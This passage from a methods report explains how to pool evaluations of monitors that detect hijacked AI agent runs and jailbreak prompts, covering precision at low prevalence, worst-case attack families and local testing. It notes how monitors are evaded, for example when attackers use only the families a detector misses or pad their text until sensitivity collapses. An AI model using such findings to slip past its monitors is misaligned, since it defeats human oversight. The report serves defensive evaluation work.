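In one test set, about half the runs were hijacked, so the detector's precision was about 80%. Across eleven audited evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. A pooled precision or F1 from such tests gives almost no information about how a detector will perform in a service where attacks are rare. Reviewers should pool sensitivity and false positive rate instead, then calculate precision using the prevalence of attacks the developer expects.

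Improving sensitivity hardly helps here. If the logistic regression caught every hijacked session at the same FPR, its precision at 2% prevalence would rise only from 7.6% to 9.6%. Halving the FPR instead would raise precision to 14%. To make half of all flags correct, the developer would need an FPR of about 1.6% at the classifier's current sensitivity, or 0.08% if only one session in a thousand were hijacked.

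Uncertainty about a small FPR affects precision far more than similar uncertainty about sensitivity. In a pool with a median sensitivity of 80%, a median FPR of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale for each, the medians give a precision of 45% at 1% prevalence. Raising sensitivity across its 95% range, from 36% to 97%, raises precision from 27% to 49%. Raising the FPR across its 95% range, from 0.14% to 6.7%, lowers precision from 85% to 11%.

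The same problem affects single evaluations. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the AlignmentCheck monitor caught 88.3% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and flagged about 15 of 392 benign ones (3.8%). At 2% prevalence, these rates give a precision of 32% (95% interval 20% to 59%). A word-frequency detector that Abbasi and colleagues also tested flagged none of 825 negative runs in AgentDrift, so its estimated precision was 100%. But its true FPR could be about 0.4%, in which case its precision would be 77% at 2% prevalence and around 15% at 0.1%.

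A detector with low precision can still be useful. At 2% prevalence, reading sessions at random would find one hijack in 50, while reading the logistic regression's flags would find about one in 13. That precision may be acceptable if a missed hijack is very harmful and each review takes a minute, but not if every flag blocks a customer. Developers can also send flagged sessions to a second, more expensive monitor. If that monitor kept 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, precision would rise to about 60% and overall sensitivity would fall to 69%. The gain in precision would be smaller if both monitors made the same mistakes.

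### An average that hides a missed attack

An attacker who knows which attacks a detector misses can use only those. The average over attack families then says little about how well the detector protects a service. With thresholds set on ToxicChat for a 5% FPR, Tehabsim and colleagues found these results for MTK:

| Monitored model | Mean sensitivity over 12 families | Worst family | Sensitivity to that family |
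|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 57.0% | Zulu | 3.4% |
| Llama-3 | 74.2% | SAA | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 60.8% | AutoDAN | 10.8% |
| Vicuna | 55.4% | SAA | 2.6% |

On Llama-3, leaving out SAA would raise the mean only to 81%, so a reader could not tell from the mean that one family gets through almost every time. The usual interval around the mean would not help either, because it describes uncertainty about the average family. Reviewers should pool each family separately and report the worst one alongside the mean.

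The mean can also lead a developer to discard a useful detector. On Llama-3, the perplexity baseline caught an average of only 23.3% of attacks, but it caught every SAA prompt, even with its threshold set for a 1% FPR. A developer who can accept a 5% FPR overall could set the baseline's threshold for 1% and MTK's for 4%. The pair would cover SAA, but MTK would be somewhat less sensitive to other attacks, and attackers might respond by writing more natural suffixes.

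The worst result should also be read with caution, because the lowest of several measurements tends to be too low by chance. If a detector truly caught 70% of attacks in each of 12 families and a team tested 20 prompts per family, the lowest measured sensitivity would average about 53%. Some families in these tests were that small, and one had only 19 prompts. Chance can't explain the SAA result on Llama-3, where MTK caught one of 500 prompts. For small families, the reviewer should give the number of cases and an interval, and ideally retest the apparent worst family on new prompts.

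Tests on a fixed set of attacks also do not show how badly a detector could perform against an opponent who adapts to it, because the opponent can change an attack until it no longer resembles the tested ones. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the attacker's text, the sensitivity of their logistic regression fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still hijack an agent.

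A mean across categories is reasonable when nobody is choosing the category to get past the detector. For example, if a guard model screens for harmful requests from users who are not trying to evade it, the developer can weight each category by how common it is in real traffic. An equal-weight average over benchmark categories does not reflect real traffic, because each category's weight depends on how many categories researchers included.

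### A deployment unlike any of the evaluations

Before using a summary point, a developer should compare the planned deployment with the record of each evaluation. If the agents use different tools, the users write in another language or the monitored model is new, the summary point describes settings that differ from the developer's own. The prediction region is a better guide, but for an unfamiliar deployment the developer should treat its width as the minimum uncertainty.

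For example, averaging AlignmentCheck's false positive rates with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo (3.8%) and AgentDrift (31.3%) on the logit scale gives about 12%. A developer with different agents has no reason to expect that rate, and two results are too few for a prediction interval. The difference matters because at 2% prevalence, the monitor's precision on AgentDrift was only 5.4%.

A small local test can deserve more weight than the pooled result. Suppose the pooled sensitivity is 60% and a detector catches 35 of 50 unsafe runs in a local test. If the pooled evaluations vary as much as the six with different thresholds did, partial pooling gives the local result about 97% of the weight. If they agree closely, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logit scale, the local result gets only 30%. Even then, the developer should move the estimate towards 60% only if the deployment resembles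 the pooled evaluations.

The false positive rate is the easier rate to test locally. Suppose the monitor scores 2,000 recent sessions and flags 60, and reviewers find that 58 of those are benign. Since nearly all sessions are benign, the false positive rate is about 58 out of 2,000, or 2.9%, and reviewers don't have to read the other 1,940 sessions to estimate it. If that rate is too high, the developer can set a new threshold on local traffic and check it on separate sessions.

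Measuring sensitivity requires known unsafe cases. A test team can stage them by running attacks against the actual agent, with its real tools connected to dummy accounts. If the monitor catches 45 of 60 staged attacks, the 95% interval for sensitivity is about 63% to 84%, provided the attacks are independent and resemble real ones. Developers who can't run such a test before launch can start with a small group of users and have people review some unflagged sessions as well as the flagged ones. They should plan using the unfavourable end of the prediction region.

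### A short decision procedure

These steps lead to one of four choices: pool to a point, pool to a curve, report the results separately, or collect new data.

1. Compare the deployment with the evaluations. If none of them is similar, collect new data locally and use the pool only for planning.
2. Check how the teams chose and reported their thresholds. If they tuned on the test labels or published only favourable cutoffs, get the scores or rerun the detector. If neither is possible, collect new data.
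3. Compare the results by attack family, type of behaviour and source of data. If performance differs greatly, or an opponent can choose the category, report the categories separately. List individual results when there are fewer than about five evaluations.
4. If the remaining evaluations share a threshold rule, pool them to a point and publish the prediction region with it.
5. If the threshold rules differ but the results lie near a common curve, pool to a curve and draw it only across the observed range of FPRs. If they are widely scattered around the curve, report them separately.
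6. Before deciding whether to deploy, calculate precision and the daily number of alerts at the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, using both ends of the range for the FPR.
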